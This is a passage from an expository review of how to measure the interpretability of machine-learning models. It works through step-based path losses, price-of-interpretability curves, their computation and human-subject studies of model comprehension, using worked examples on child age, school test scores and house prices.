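When γ is below 1, a detour can lower the loss of a path to a bad model. The model that uses weight alone has a coefficient of −0.94 and an error of 4.74. At γ = 0.5, going straight to it gives a loss of 0.5 × 4.74 = 2.37. A user could instead build the whole age model by path A and then delete height. The errors are then 1.13, 0.25 and 4.74, and the loss is only 1.22. If the user pauses at the age model for one step before deleting height, the loss falls to 0.96. Each delay halves the weight on the final error, so the path with the lowest loss is a long detour through better models. This cannot happen when γ is at least 1, because a longer path then never reduces the weight on the final error. That is a good reason to avoid lower values, even for users who care most about the first steps. Bertsimas and colleagues use γ = 1 when they apply the method to linear regression.

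### Users who stop early

The weights αₖ can also represent the chance that the user stops at step k, which is easier to observe. A busy user may read one line of a model and act on it, while another reads to the end. With αₖ defined this way, the weighted sum is the average error of the model the user ends up with.

Suppose a user of the age model is equally likely to stop after the first step or the second. The average error is then 0.5 × 1.13 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.69 for path A and 0.41 for path G, so path G is better. If the chance of stopping after the first step is only 10%, the averages are 0.34 for A and 0.39 for G, so path A is better. The two paths have the same average error when that chance is about 16%.

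If the chance of stopping at step k is proportional to γᵏ, the user is γ times as likely to stop at each step as at the one before. With γ = 1, the user is equally likely to stop at any step. With two steps and γ = 5, the user stops after the first step one time in six, which is close to the probability at which A and G tie.

The same person may need different paths at different times. *Learning decision catalogues for situated decision making* (Heid, Hanselle and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people weighed several features when they had enough time but relied on only one or very few when they were in a hurry. A doctor might therefore do better with path G in an emergency and path A in a routine appointment.

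*Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* applies this idea to a city planner who wants to know what affects the number of daily bicycle trips. The data cover 731 days and 18 features, and the planner is equally likely to want a model with any number of features from one to seven. The best path starts with how warm it feels, then adds the number of days since the records began, humidity and four more features. Its average error is 0.145. The average error is 0.150 for a sequence of seven models chosen with the Lasso, in which every coefficient may change whenever a feature is added.

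The difference in error is small, but the path is much shorter to read. The path changes one coefficient at a time, so seven numbers describe all seven models, while the Lasso sequence needs 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 numbers.

Stopping chances are harder to use when paths differ in length. Someone who finishes path A after two steps still has a model with an error of 0.25 at step three, but the cost sequence has a zero there. With three equally likely stopping points, A's average error is (1.13 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.54, but the weighted sum is 0.46. The zero makes sense if the loss measures the effort of reading on, since a user who has finished has nothing more to read, but not if the sum is meant to be an average prediction error. Bertsimas and colleagues avoid the problem by using stopping chances only to compare paths with the same number of steps.

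In a probabilistic scoring list, when the user stops depends on the case. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Hanselle, Heid and colleagues, 2024) describes a scoring system that the user works through in a fixed order, with an updated probability after each feature. The user stops once the probability is high or low enough for a decision. In the paper's illustration, one kind of case reaches a probability of 0.9 after three of the four features, so a user satisfied with 0.9 can skip the last one. If that feature were absent, the probability would fall to 0.7, so stopping early can change the decision. A developer could use past cases to estimate how likely a user is to stop at each step, without guessing how patient users are.

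The conflict between a good early model and a good final model may often be milder than in the age example, where the two features are strongly correlated. Heid and colleagues tested ways to build sequences of scoring systems that grow from very simple to more complex, and found that greedy search was hard to beat.

### Equal errors, unequal clarity

The first condition for a coherent loss excludes much of what makes a model understandable. Suppose someone replaces "height" in path A with "measurement 17", a column with the same numbers but no explanation of what they measure. The errors are still 1.13 and 0.25, so the two paths are equally clear under every coherent loss. But a user can no longer judge whether the coefficient makes sense.

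The cost sequence also doesn't measure how much the user has to learn at each step. If a step could change all the coefficients, a two-step path could start with the best model for height alone and then move to the age model. Its errors would be 0.42 and 0.25, which is at least as good as A, C and G at every step. But at the second step the user would have to replace 1.27 with 2.12 while also learning the coefficient for weight. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, take this burden into account when they explain house prices in stages. They first give factors for typical houses, such as $17,000 per bathroom, and then what to add for unusual ones, such as another $51,000 per bathroom in large houses. Their method leaves as many factors as possible unchanged so that people have less to remember.

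The best reply is that these judgements belong in the step neighbourhood. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* describes a step as whatever a user in a particular application considers a simple building block. If "measurement 17" means nothing to the user, no step should introduce it. If changing two coefficients at once is too much, the analyst can allow only one change per step, as in the table of paths. The first condition then requires only that paths made of equally acceptable steps, with the same errors, be equally clear.

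This reply works for features that are either clear or meaningless, but many are in between. The analyst could require an extra step to explain an unfamiliar feature before using it. If weight needed such a step, path A would have the errors 1.13, 1.13 and 0.25, and its loss at γ = 1 would rise from 1.38 to 2.51. As with SLIM's penalties, someone would still have to find out from users which features need an extra step. And if the analyst accepts a feature such as the "growth index", the whole age model can be built in a single step, and the loss falls from 1.28 to 0.25.

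### When the last step corrects the first

Under any coherent loss, removing the last step of a path never makes it less interpretable. In path B, the first model predicts that heavier children are younger, and the second corrects this by adding height. At γ = 1, the loss is 4.99 for the whole path and 4.74 without the second step. The shorter path therefore counts as slightly more interpretable, even though it leaves the user with a false belief.

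One defence of the condition is that the shorter path leads to a different model, and a false model may well be easier to understand than a true one. The predictive cost is meant to rule out such a model. If the analyst minimises c(m) + λL, the total is 0.25 + 4.99λ for the whole path and 4.74 + 4.74λ for the shortened one. The analyst would therefore drop the correction only if λ were above about 18, which would mean caring far more about interpretability than about accuracy. In any case, nobody would explain the age model by path B, since A and C both have lower losses at γ = 1.

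This is convincing when the purpose is to choose a model, but less so when the model is already in use and someone has to decide how much of it to explain. Bo and colleagues warn that very short explanations can be too simple to reflect a complex system's decisions and can mislead users. An applicant who hears only the first step of a lender's model may understand that step perfectly and still be wrong about why the lender refused the loan. The explainer therefore needs to consider not only the explanation's length but also how far the shortened version differs from the model that made the decision, and the cost sequence doesn't show that difference.

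### A loss that includes the model's own error

The last term in a path's loss is the error of the model at its end, so a plot of predictive error against interpretability loss has the same error on both axes, once by itself and once as part of a sum. At γ = 1, this term makes up 0.25 of path A's loss of 1.38, or 18%, and at γ = 10 it makes up 69%. For a model one step from the start, the loss of the direct path is γ times the error, so the less accurate of two such models has the higher interpretability loss even if both are equally easy to read.

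Errors that no model could remove also affect how the paths rank. Suppose that a clinic records children's ages carelessly, which adds 0.5 to the mean squared error of every model. At γ = 1, path A's loss rises by 1.0 to 2.38 because it has two steps, and path C's rises by 1.5 to 2.78 because it has three. Path A replaces path C as the better explanation, although neither the models nor their readers have changed. Adding about 0.1 would have been enough to reverse the ranking.

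The overlap between the axes matters little when choosing a model. An analyst who minimises c(m) + λL counts the final error twice, which only gives it more weight. Bertsimas and colleagues use this when they treat the whole problem as a search for the path with the lowest weighted sum. It is also reasonable to let errors affect interpretability to some extent, because people struggle to make sense of a model that contradicts what they know, as the first step of path B does.

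The effect of careless records is harder to defend. The analyst could remove it by subtracting the lowest achievable error from every term. For the age model, the costs would then be 0.88 and 0 on path A, and 0.35, 0.18 and 0 on path C, with or without the careless records. But extra steps at the most accurate model would have zero cost, so the analyst would also have to add a fixed amount for each step.

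### Choosing γ for real users

Bertsimas and colleagues support the framework by showing that it reproduces familiar counts and gives sensible rankings in examples such as the iris trees, but they do not test it on users. These results suggest that the definition matches what researchers already believed, but they do not show that people find paths with a low loss easier to follow. Heid and colleagues caution that how hard a model is to understand seems to depend on considerably more than its size on paper. Researchers who want to test the framework on users could start with the dataset that Heid, Kornowicz and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MSL* for studying how non-experts make decisions together with scoring lists that they read one feature at a time.

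*The Price of Interpretability* also does not explain how to find a user's γ. If users can stop early, an analyst could record how often they stop at each step and use those frequencies as the weights. Otherwise, the analyst could ask users to compare paths. Someone who finds path C easier to follow than path A would have a γ below about 1.14, and someone who finds A easier than G would have a γ above about 5. The analyst would have to ask only about ease of understanding, because users may otherwise prefer A to G for its accuracy.

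Such comparisons could also show that the framework is wrong about a user. If someone finds C easier than A, and A easier than G, no value of γ fits both answers. No other coherent loss fits them either, because G has a lower cost than C at every step.

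## Computing the price of interpretability

A price curve is the Pareto front of predictive error against interpretability loss, giving the lowest error a model can have at each level of loss. The price of a given level of interpretability is the error at that level minus the lowest error anywhere on the curve.

For the step-based loss, drawing this curve looks difficult, because a model's loss is itself the result of a search over all the paths that lead to it. Proposition 1 of *The Price of Interpretability* merges the two searches. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues solve

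minimise c(m_K) + λ × Σ αₖc(mₖ) over all lengths K ≥ 0 and all paths of length K

where λ is the extra error that the analyst would accept to lower the loss by one unit. Choosing a model and then its best path comes to the same thing as choosing a path outright, so one search is enough. The expression is again a weighted sum of the errors along the path, except that the last error has a weight of 1 + λα_K instead of λα_K. Anyone who can find the best path of a fixed length can therefore trace the curve by repeating the calculation for different values of K and λ.

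Every solution with a positive λ is Pareto-optimal. If another model improved on its error or its loss without worsening the other, that model would have a lower total, and the search would have returned it instead.

For the model that estimates a child's age, with γ = 1, the search gives these results:

| λ | Steps | Coefficients (height, weight) | Error | Interpretability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
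| 5 | 0 | (0, 0) | 2.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (1.27, 0) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 2 | (1.85, −0.69) | 0.26 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 3 | (2.10, −0.92) | 0.25 | 1.26 |

A user who can manage an interpretability loss of only 0.42 must accept an error 0.17 higher than the best model's. Allowing a loss of 1.01 removes most of that difference, and the last increase, to 1.26, lowers the error by only 0.014.

As with the penalty on a model's size, the weighted sum misses the parts of the front that are not convex. The model (1.51, −0.39), reached through (1.51, 0), is on the front with an error of 0.32 and a loss of 0.79, but no λ selects it. The one-step model has a lower total when λ is above about 0.29, and a more accurate two-step model does when λ is below that. The search misses all the two-step models on the front with errors between about 0.29 and 0.35. An analyst can recover them by keeping the best path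 of each length instead of only the best overall. With K fixed at 2 and λ = 1, the solution is (1.51, −0.39).

### How long the path can be

The search covers paths of any length, so the analyst needs to know when to stop. Proposition 2 gives a limit for γ ≥ 1. The argument compares long paths with the path of length zero, which leaves the base model unchanged. With γ = 1, every step adds at least λ times the lowest achievable error to the total. After enough steps, these additions alone exceed the base model's error, so a longer path cannot be the best. The limit is

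K ≤ c_max / (λ × c_min)

where c_min is the lowest error and c_max the highest. A linear model's squared error has no upper limit, but the proof uses c_max only as a ceiling on the base model's error, so the starting error will do. In the age example, the starting error is 2.04 and the lowest is 0.25. For λ = 0.1 the limit is 2.04 / (0.1 × 0.25) = 81.6, so the analyst can ignore paths of more than 81 steps. For λ = 1 it is 8.16, or 8 steps.

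When γ is above 1, the limit is

K ≤ log(1 + (γ − 1)c_max / (λγc_min)) / log γ

which for γ = 2 and λ = 0.1 allows only 5 steps.

These limits are loose. At λ = 0.1, the limit in the age example is 81 steps, but the best path has two. The analyst can tighten the limit during the search. The best two-step path has a total of 0.365, and any path of K steps has a total of at least 0.25 + 0.025K. This minimum exceeds 0.365 when K is 5 or more, so the analyst only has to check lengths 3 and 4.

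The limit disappears if some model fits the data perfectly, because c_min is then zero. Proposition 2 also doesn't cover values of γ below 1, where a long detour can lower a path's loss.

### Finding the best path of a given length

For linear models, Bertsimas and colleagues write the fixed-length problem as an integer programme whose unknowns are the coefficients of all K models. It minimises the sum of the models' errors, subject to the condition that each model differs from the one before in at most one coefficient. Solvers have a built-in way to express this condition, called a special ordered set of type 1: a list of variables, at most one of which may be non-zero. Here the variables are the changes in the coefficients from one model to the next.

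Standard solvers can find a provably optimal path for up to about 10 features and 10 steps. The number of cases hardly affects this limit, because the squared error of a linear model depends on the data only through a small table of averages and correlations.

The programme for trees extends the one that finds the best tree of a given size. It describes K trees at once, the k-th with exactly k splits. Extra constraints make each tree keep all the splits of the previous one, with the same features and thresholds, so that the sequence is a path. Solving this programme on the small iris dataset showed that the "good" tree, with a loss of 9 at γ = 1, is the most interpretable of all trees up to two splits deep that misclassify 2 flowers.

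Larger problems need a faster method, even if it gives no proof. For linear models, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues use a local improvement heuristic. It separates two decisions, which coefficient to change at each step and by how much. Once the order of the coefficients is fixed, finding the best amounts is an easy problem. Finding the best order is hard, since 6 features and 10 steps allow about 60 million orders. The heuristic therefore works as follows:

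1. Start with any order and find the best amounts for it.
2. Pick one step at random.
3. Try each feature in turn at that step, leaving the other features in the order as they are, and recompute all the amounts each time.
4. Keep the order with the lowest total and return to step 2.

Suppose we want the best two-step path in the age example, counting both errors equally, and start with weight followed by height. The lowest total for this order is 1.94. If the heuristic picks the first step to revise, it replaces weight with height, which gives "height, height" and a total of 0.84. Changing the same coefficient twice in a row achieves no more than changing it once. When the heuristic later picks the second step, it replaces height with weight, and the total falls to 0.78, the lowest possible.

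Changing one step at a time can get stuck at an order that no single replacement improves. A variant picks q steps at once and tries every combination of features for them. With 6 features and q = 2, it tries 36 combinations per round instead of 6.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested the heuristic on a dataset with 100 rows and 6 features, in which the task is to predict how prestigious people consider an occupation. They looked for the best path of 10 steps:

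| Method | Time | Gap to the best path |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver (Gurobi) | 5.078 s | none |
| Heuristic, q = 1 | 0.004 s | 0.02% |
| Heuristic, q = 2 | 0.019 s | none |

The heuristic was hundreds of times faster than the exact solver, and its solution was almost as good. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one small problem, of the kind the exact solver can handle anyway. On a problem too large for the exact solver, nobody could measure how much worse the heuristic's solution was.

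### Updating a model of school test scores

The task in the most detailed example is to predict the average test scores of California schools in 1998–1999 from ten features, all rescaled to have the same spread. The analyst already has a model with one feature, the percentage of students who qualify for a subsidised lunch, and wants to improve it without confusing the people who use it. The path therefore starts from the old model instead of from zero, so its loss measures only the changes those people would have to learn.

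The old model has an error of 0.122, and the best linear model with all ten features has an error of 0.095. From the price curve, Bertsimas and colleagues chose a model four steps away:

| Step | Change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Old model: subsidised lunch −0.87 | 0.122 |
| 1 | Add average income in the district, 0.23 | 0.122 |
| 2 | Change subsidised lunch to −0.59 | 0.117 |
| 3 | Add percentage of English learners, −0.18 | 0.099 |
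| 4 | Add spending per student, 0.07 | 0.097 |

Four changes remove 0.025 of the 0.027 difference in error between the old model and the best one. The printed errors seem to be half the mean squared error, since a single rescaled feature with a coefficient of −0.87 should leave a mean squared error of 1 − 0.87² = 0.24. This doesn't affect any comparison between the models.

For this choice, λ was about 0.022. The errors along the path add up to 0.435, so the total is 0.097 + 0.022 × 0.435 = 0.107, compared with 0.122 for keeping the old model. The fourth step lowers the error by 0.002 and raises the penalty by about the same amount (0.097 × 0.022), so the total stays roughly the same.

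The first step gives the user a new coefficient to learn but leaves the error unchanged, because an income coefficient of 0.23 is too large at that point. The error is a parabola in this coefficient, with the same value at 0 and at 0.23, so its minimum is about halfway between. A coefficient of roughly 0.12 would have reduced the error to about 0.115.

But 0.23 is the value that suits the final model. Starting the path with 0.12 would have left the coefficient too small in every later model or required a fifth step to correct it. A fifth step would add almost 0.1 to the path's loss, while setting the coefficient too high at the first step adds only about 0.007.

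Income also has to be added before the lunch coefficient is changed. When subsidised lunch is the only variable in the model, its best coefficient is −0.87, and changing it to −0.59 would raise the error to about 0.16. Once the model includes income, the same change lowers the error, presumably because the old coefficient partly reflected how poor the district was.

Bertsimas and colleagues compare this path with two others. The greedy path predicts better at first but does not reach the best model. The other path adds the coefficients of the best model one at a time, each at its final value, and predicts well only when all of them are in place. Paths G and A in the age example have the same strengths and weaknesses. The chosen path lies between these extremes and includes a step with no immediate benefit when later steps more than make up for it.

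### Changing the step changes the price

So far, each step for a linear model has changed one coefficient by any amount. An analyst who defines the step differently gets a different curve from the same data.

Alternatively, each step could add a feature and refit all the coefficients. The set of features then determines the coefficients, so only the order in which the user sees the features remains to be chosen. In the age example, the full model has a loss of 0.42 + 0.25 = 0.67 at γ = 1, compared with 1.28 when each step can change only one coefficient. If the application allows a loss of up to 0.7, refitting lets the user have the best model, and the price is zero. With one coefficient at a time, the best model within the limit is (1.27, 0), and the price is 0.17. Refitting appears to lower the price only because the loss ignores the effort of relearning the height coefficient.

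The formula that Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues give for this step is looser than their description, because it limits how many features the next model may have but does not require that model to keep the earlier ones. Under the formula as written, a single step could replace every feature in the model. An analyst who wants to compute the price of interpretability for a particular order of features has to add that requirement.

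For scoring systems, they also suggest letting a step change a coefficient by any whole number of points, instead of adding a single point. The stroke score CHADS₂ then takes five steps instead of six, so the choice makes little difference there. The sleep apnoea score takes 5 steps instead of 18, because it gives some features four or six points. One-point steps therefore penalize large point values as well as the number of features.

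Building groups in steps can also keep them stable while someone decides how many to use. A company that sorts its customers into four types and then into five may find that the two sets have little in common. If each step may only split one existing group, the fifth type comes from dividing one of the four, and the other three stay the same. The company can then compare the two sets by looking at a single split. But the five types may fit the customers less well than the best five an unrestricted search would find.

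### What the curve leaves out

These curves show training errors, so they may exaggerate the price of interpretability. The best linear model for the California schools has ten features and an error of 0.095, but its advantage over the model with an error of 0.097 could vanish or reverse on schools outside the training data.

The framework allows two remedies. The analyst can add a regularisation term to the predictive cost, which penalises large coefficients and so makes the model less likely to fit noise in the data. Alternatively, the analyst can plot each model's test error instead of its training error. The resulting curve may no longer fall steadily, because a model on the front for the training data may not be on it for the test data.

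Errors on new data can differ substantially from errors on the fitted data. In *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024) plotted a similar trade-off for linear models on synthetic data with 100 cases and 10 features. The errors on new data differed from those on the fitted data by around 20%, many times the 2% difference between 0.097 and 0.095.

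The price of interpretability also depends on the dataset, the class of models and the definition of interpretability. The California curve compares only linear models, so it cannot show how much accuracy the school authorities would gain from a large neural network. The curve does not apply to users who find a different kind of step natural. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) builds this dependence on the user into a general design method, in which the analyst first specifies who has to understand the model and then derives constraints that can go into the training objective.

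### Models that change over time

Later work seems to have used the idea of a price more than the paths themselves. *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning* (Garcia, Steimle and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to plans for treating high blood pressure, where the model recommends a treatment instead of making a prediction.

The closest relative of an interpretable path is a sequence of models that an organisation retrains as new data arrive. Doctors who have learned how a model works may lose trust in it if the next version relies on different features. Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues therefore look for a sequence f₁, f₂, …, f_B, one model for each retraining date, that solves

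minimise d(f₁, f₂) + d(f₂, f₃) + … + d(f_B₋₁, f_B)

subject to the error of each model being at most 1 + α times the lowest achievable at that date. The distance d measures how much a model changes. For linear models, it can be the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients.

On an interpretable path, every step has to be simple and the analyst minimises the errors, whereas in a retraining sequence, every model has to be accurate and the analyst minimises the size of the steps. The researchers do not present retraining sequences as an extension of interpretable paths. The tolerance α limits what they call the price of stability, and they prefer this limit to a weighted sum because hospitals have strict requirements for accuracy.

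To solve the problem, they train a set of candidate models for each date and discard those that are not accurate enough. They then choose one candidate per date so that the total distance between successive models is as small as possible. This is a shortest-path problem, which computers can solve quickly. The method may miss better sequences that use models outside the candidate sets. On the synthetic data, the resulting loss was 1–3% for tolerances of up to 3%.

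They tested the method on records of 168,815 patients at a hospital system in Connecticut, where the model predicts which patients will die or move to hospice care. For logistic regression, which adapts the linear model to predict probabilities, a tolerance of 1% reduced the changes between versions by 47% and lowered accuracy on later patients by 0.5%. A tolerance of 5% reduced the changes by 70% and lowered accuracy by 0.9%.

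The paper's results include exceptions to its claim that the loss of accuracy on new data is always well below the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, neural networks lost 15% on the hospital data. The tolerance applies to the data used for choosing the models, so it does not limit the loss on later patients. As with the California curve, the loss of accuracy that users experience may differ from the one the analyst set in advance.

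The change between versions can also be defined in more than one way. *Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024) compares the predictions of the old and new models. This would miss a new version that makes the same predictions for different reasons, a change that a user who has learned the old model would notice. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, compare the models' parts instead. Their models add up a separate curve for each feature and a surface for some pairs of features, and they measure the average squared difference between the old and new versions of each curve and surface. On three public car insurance datasets, they found that simple steps, such as keeping the training settings fixed from one version to the next, could make the models substantially more stable with a negligible effect on accuracy.

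## Costs measured on the people who use a model

Every interpretability loss described so far rests on an analyst's assumption about users, for example that five coefficients are easier to take in than ten. The alternative is to have people work with the models and measure how hard they find it. The analyst then has to decide what to measure. With the nurses who add up early warning scores, a researcher could record any of the following:

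- time: how long a nurse takes to work out a score
- errors in predicting the model: how often the nurse's total differs from the one the model gives
- stated preference: which of two scoring charts the nurse says is easier
- quality of the final decision: how often the nurse calls a doctor for the patients who need one, and only for them

These measures may not agree. A nurse may prefer a familiar chart that takes longer to add up, or may work out all the scores correctly and then ignore them.

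### Timing people as they use a model

Lage and colleagues measure time. They treat the choice of a model as a problem in Bayesian statistics and look for the model M with the highest value of

p(X|M) × p(M)

where p(X|M) is higher the better M fits the data X, and p(M), the prior, is higher the faster people can work with M. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of two costs, one for prediction and one for interpretability, so the expression has the same form as c(m) + λL(m). In their version, p(X|M) is the same for all models above a chosen accuracy. The search is therefore for the model that people find quickest to use among those that are accurate enough.

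Finding p(M) for even one model takes a study with human subjects, and there may be hundreds of candidates. The procedure keeps the number of studies small:

1. Train a large and varied set of models and discard those below the accuracy threshold.
2. Pick one model and give people a quiz about it. Each question shows a decision tree and the facts of one case, and asks what the tree predicts. The model's score is a fixed maximum time minus the average response time.
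3. Use the response times so far to estimate those of the untested models. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for this kind of interpolation, gives each untested model an estimate and a margin of uncertainty. It assumes that models that rely on similar features take similar amounts of time.
4. Subtract the margin from each estimate, test the model with the lowest result, and return to step 3.

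Suppose the estimates are 20 seconds, give or take 2, for one tree and 23 seconds, give or take 6, for another. The procedure tests the second tree, because its time could plausibly be as low as 17 seconds.

Lage and colleagues ran ten rounds of this search on each of two datasets, training 500 trees per dataset. One set of trees predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The subjects were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, nine for the mushrooms and seven for the incomes. Each quiz had eight questions. Response times fell over the ten rounds, to about the same level as for the trees that did best on standard proxies.

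The search selected a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths from the first question to a prediction for the mushroom data, and a tree with the fewest features for the income data. The search had no access to these counts, so the result suggests that no single count would have suited both datasets. This evidence is tentative because, with so few subjects, the differences in response time were not statistically significant.

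A simulation gives another reason to measure the cost on people, even crudely. The researchers treated one proxy as the true human cost and ranked the models by another. The best model by the first proxy could rank far down by the second. Estimating the right proxy from a small sample of cases could work better than computing the wrong one exactly.

The choice of subjects mattered a great deal. In a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 33 people worked with a tree with medium-length paths and 24 others with a tree with long paths. The average times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, so the pilot showed no clear difference between the trees. Each tree had a different group of people, and some people are faster than others. A full search with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000. The later experiments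 had the same few people judge every tree, which removed most of this variation but let them improve with practice. One person who took the same quiz ten times became about two seconds faster, a small change compared with the differences between trees.

Response time is also a flawed cost, because a tree that people misread quickly scores better than one they read correctly but slowly. This probably did little harm here, since accuracy was above 85%. The score is also an average over the group, so it gives everyone the same interpretability loss.

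### A separate ranking for each user

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, give each user a loss of their own. Their method, ML-PIE, searches for formulas that predict a number or a category, and the user steers the search by saying which formulas are easier. It works as follows:

1. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 256 random formulas. In each of 50 generations, it combines and alters the more promising ones to produce new formulas.
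2. Meanwhile, the user sees two formulas at a time and clicks on the more interpretable one.
3. A neural network learns from these clicks to give each formula a score. It uses six properties of the formula, including its size, the number of distinct variables and how deeply operations such as logarithms are nested.
4. The algorithm treats this score as a second objective beside predictive error. At the end, the user gets a set of formulas that trade one against the other.

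To save the user's time, ML-PIE requests feedback on the formulas whose scores are least certain. It computes each score ten times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and a large spread in the results indicates uncertainty. The network starts by learning to imitate a general estimator of interpretability that Virgolin and some of the same colleagues had earlier fitted to the answers of 334 people.

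If the user prefers the first formula, training minimises the second formula's score minus the first's. Only the order of the scores matters, so they have no unit. An analyst can limit response time to 30 seconds, but a limit of 0.4 on one of these scores would be meaningless. The evolutionary search works without a unit because it uses the scores only to rank formulas.

Sixty-one engineering students in Italy and Sweden tried the method on data on Boston house prices and German credit decisions. A run took about ten minutes. Virgolin and colleagues compared the resulting rankings using a measure of disagreement that is 0 for identical rankings and averages 1 for random ones. Two users' rankings differed by 0.13 on average, though some pairs differed far more. A user's ranking differed by about 0.2 from the general estimator's and by 0.25 from a ranking by size.

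These averages are better evidence for measuring people than for personalisation. Users agreed with each other more than with a count of parts, so a single score trained on everybody's clicks might have captured most of what the count misses. But some of the agreement may come from the networks' shared starting point.

Personal scores sometimes reduce accuracy. For the Boston formulas in the middle of each trade-off, the test error was 28.9 with the personal score, 19% higher than the 24.2 with size. The middle of one trade-off need not be as easy to read as the middle of another, so the difference can't be attributed to personalisation alone. Virgolin and colleagues attribute the higher error to noise in the network's scores. On the German data, the personal score did no worse than size.

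At the end, the students blindly compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from searches that used size or the general estimator. For simpler formulas, the search method made almost no difference. For more complex ones on the Boston data, the students preferred the formulas from their own run to those chosen by size, by about 20%. On the German data, they preferred the formulas chosen by size, by about 7%, probably because even the accurate formulas there were simple sums.

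Virgolin and colleagues call the overall preference marginal, and think this is likely because the students did not know what variables such as x₁₂ stood for and could judge only a formula's shape. The form also printed each formula's size underneath, which may have influenced their choices. The students did not have to use the formulas, so the experiment measured only stated preference.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

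Personalisation need not reduce accuracy if many models predict about equally well. A Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is close to the lowest achieved. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues looked for each user's preferred model within such a set.

They trained 92 generalised additive models to predict bicycle rentals. Like Côté and Côté's car insurance models, these add up curves for single features and surfaces for some pairs of features, and users read them as a page of graphs. All 92 explained at least 83% of the variance in rentals, but they looked quite different. Some left out wind speed or the day of the week, and some had smoother curves. The number of surfaces ranged from one to three.

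The 108 participants each had at least two years of management experience and played managers at a bicycle rental company. After a tutorial, they looked at a series of models and rated how helpful each was on a scale from 1 to 7. For each person, the software converted the ratings to +1 or −1 and fitted a reward model, which gives a weight to each setting, such as "two surfaces" or "no wind speed". To choose the next model, it randomly drew a plausible value for each weight and picked the model whose settings had the highest total. Uncertain weights varied widely between draws, so the software kept trying those settings until their weights became more certain.

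Finally, 53 participants received the model that suited their ratings, and the other 55 received one of the 92 at random. Everyone then wrote five insights for the company. The researchers scored each insight from 0 to 6 for how specific it was, how well it fitted the business context and how complex its analysis was.

The 53 people with personalised models ended up with 44 different ones, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as evidence that users have distinct needs. Giving each person one of 92 models at random would produce about 40 different ones on average, which weakens that evidence. The researchers also found that users rated particular settings more consistently than coin tosses would, but someone who rates every model as helpful is also consistent, without distinguishing between settings. One participant's ratings, which the paper plots in full, are more convincing because that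 person consistently liked some settings and disliked others.

Personalisation did not measurably improve understanding. The insights scored 1.82 on average with personalised models and 1.88 with random ones. Users also did not clearly prefer their personalised models. Their ratings of usefulness, ease of use and mental effort did not differ significantly, and the difference in perceived helpfulness fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

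The choice of model may still matter despite this result. Most of the insights merely described the graphs, so the scores may be a poor measure of understanding. Average usefulness was about 6 out of 7 in both groups, which left little room for improvement. With only five features, perhaps all 92 models were easy enough to understand.

### Whether fewer parts mean less work

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) compared a count of a model's parts with reading time. If such counts closely tracked human cost, measuring people would be unnecessary. The study used additive models and counted the sections of each curve between its turning points, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. A feature with a straight-line effect could appear as a line on a graph or as a bar whose length gives the slope.

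In a first study, 305 people each studied one of 27 displays for a memory test while researchers recorded their reading time. Displays with more graphs took longer to read. A curved graph added nearly three times as much to the logarithm of reading time as a bar did. A straight-line graph added about one and a half times as much as a bar, although the two convey the same kind of effect. A count of features would score each of the three as 1.

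It is less clear that bends in a curve slow readers down. In most displays, the number of sections rose with the number of curves, so the study could not separate their effects. When the fitted equation included both, the weight on sections was negative. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) examines the same property, the number of peaks and troughs, but relates it to the mental effort people report. Abdul and colleagues' equation explained only about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time, even with the reader's age and accuracy of recall included.

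In a second study, Abdul and colleagues compared three models of Boston house prices: a linear model shown as bars, a full additive model shown as curves, and COGAM, a mixture of the two simplified to reduce reading time. People read the bars and the mixture faster than the full set of curves, and remembered them better. But when participants saw their display again and had to say how much the price would change if a factor went from one value to another, those with the full set of curves answered most accurately and those with the bars least accurately. A user can read two heights off a curve and compare them, but has to multiply to work out the change from a bar.

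A loss based on reading time would therefore favour the bars, which are the worst of the three displays for finding out what would have changed the outcome, the very thing a refused loan applicant wants to know. People's own impressions would not help choose between the displays, because reported mental effort did not differ between them and the paper is inconsistent about which one people found easiest to understand. The results also apply only to people who are good with graphs, since about four in five of those who attempted the second study failed a screening test.

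### Understanding a model and using it well

A model that people can predict accurately may still not help them decide. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box. The researchers chose flats for which the two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions in nearly every case, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

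In the first experiment, 1,250 people were shown the details of each flat, guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, u_m the participant's guess at it, u_a the participant's own estimate and a the actual price, then

- |m − u_m| is the error in predicting the model,
- |m − u_a| is how far the participant departs from the model, and
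- |a − u_a| is the error of the final decision.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. Those who saw all eight coefficients were worst, even compared with people who saw none. The number of coefficients matters for this task, but only when people can see them.

The advantage did not carry over to decisions. On ordinary flats, people followed the two-feature model with visible coefficients no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although they said they were slightly more confident in the two-feature model (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale). They would have done better to follow the model completely, because on average it was more accurate than they were.

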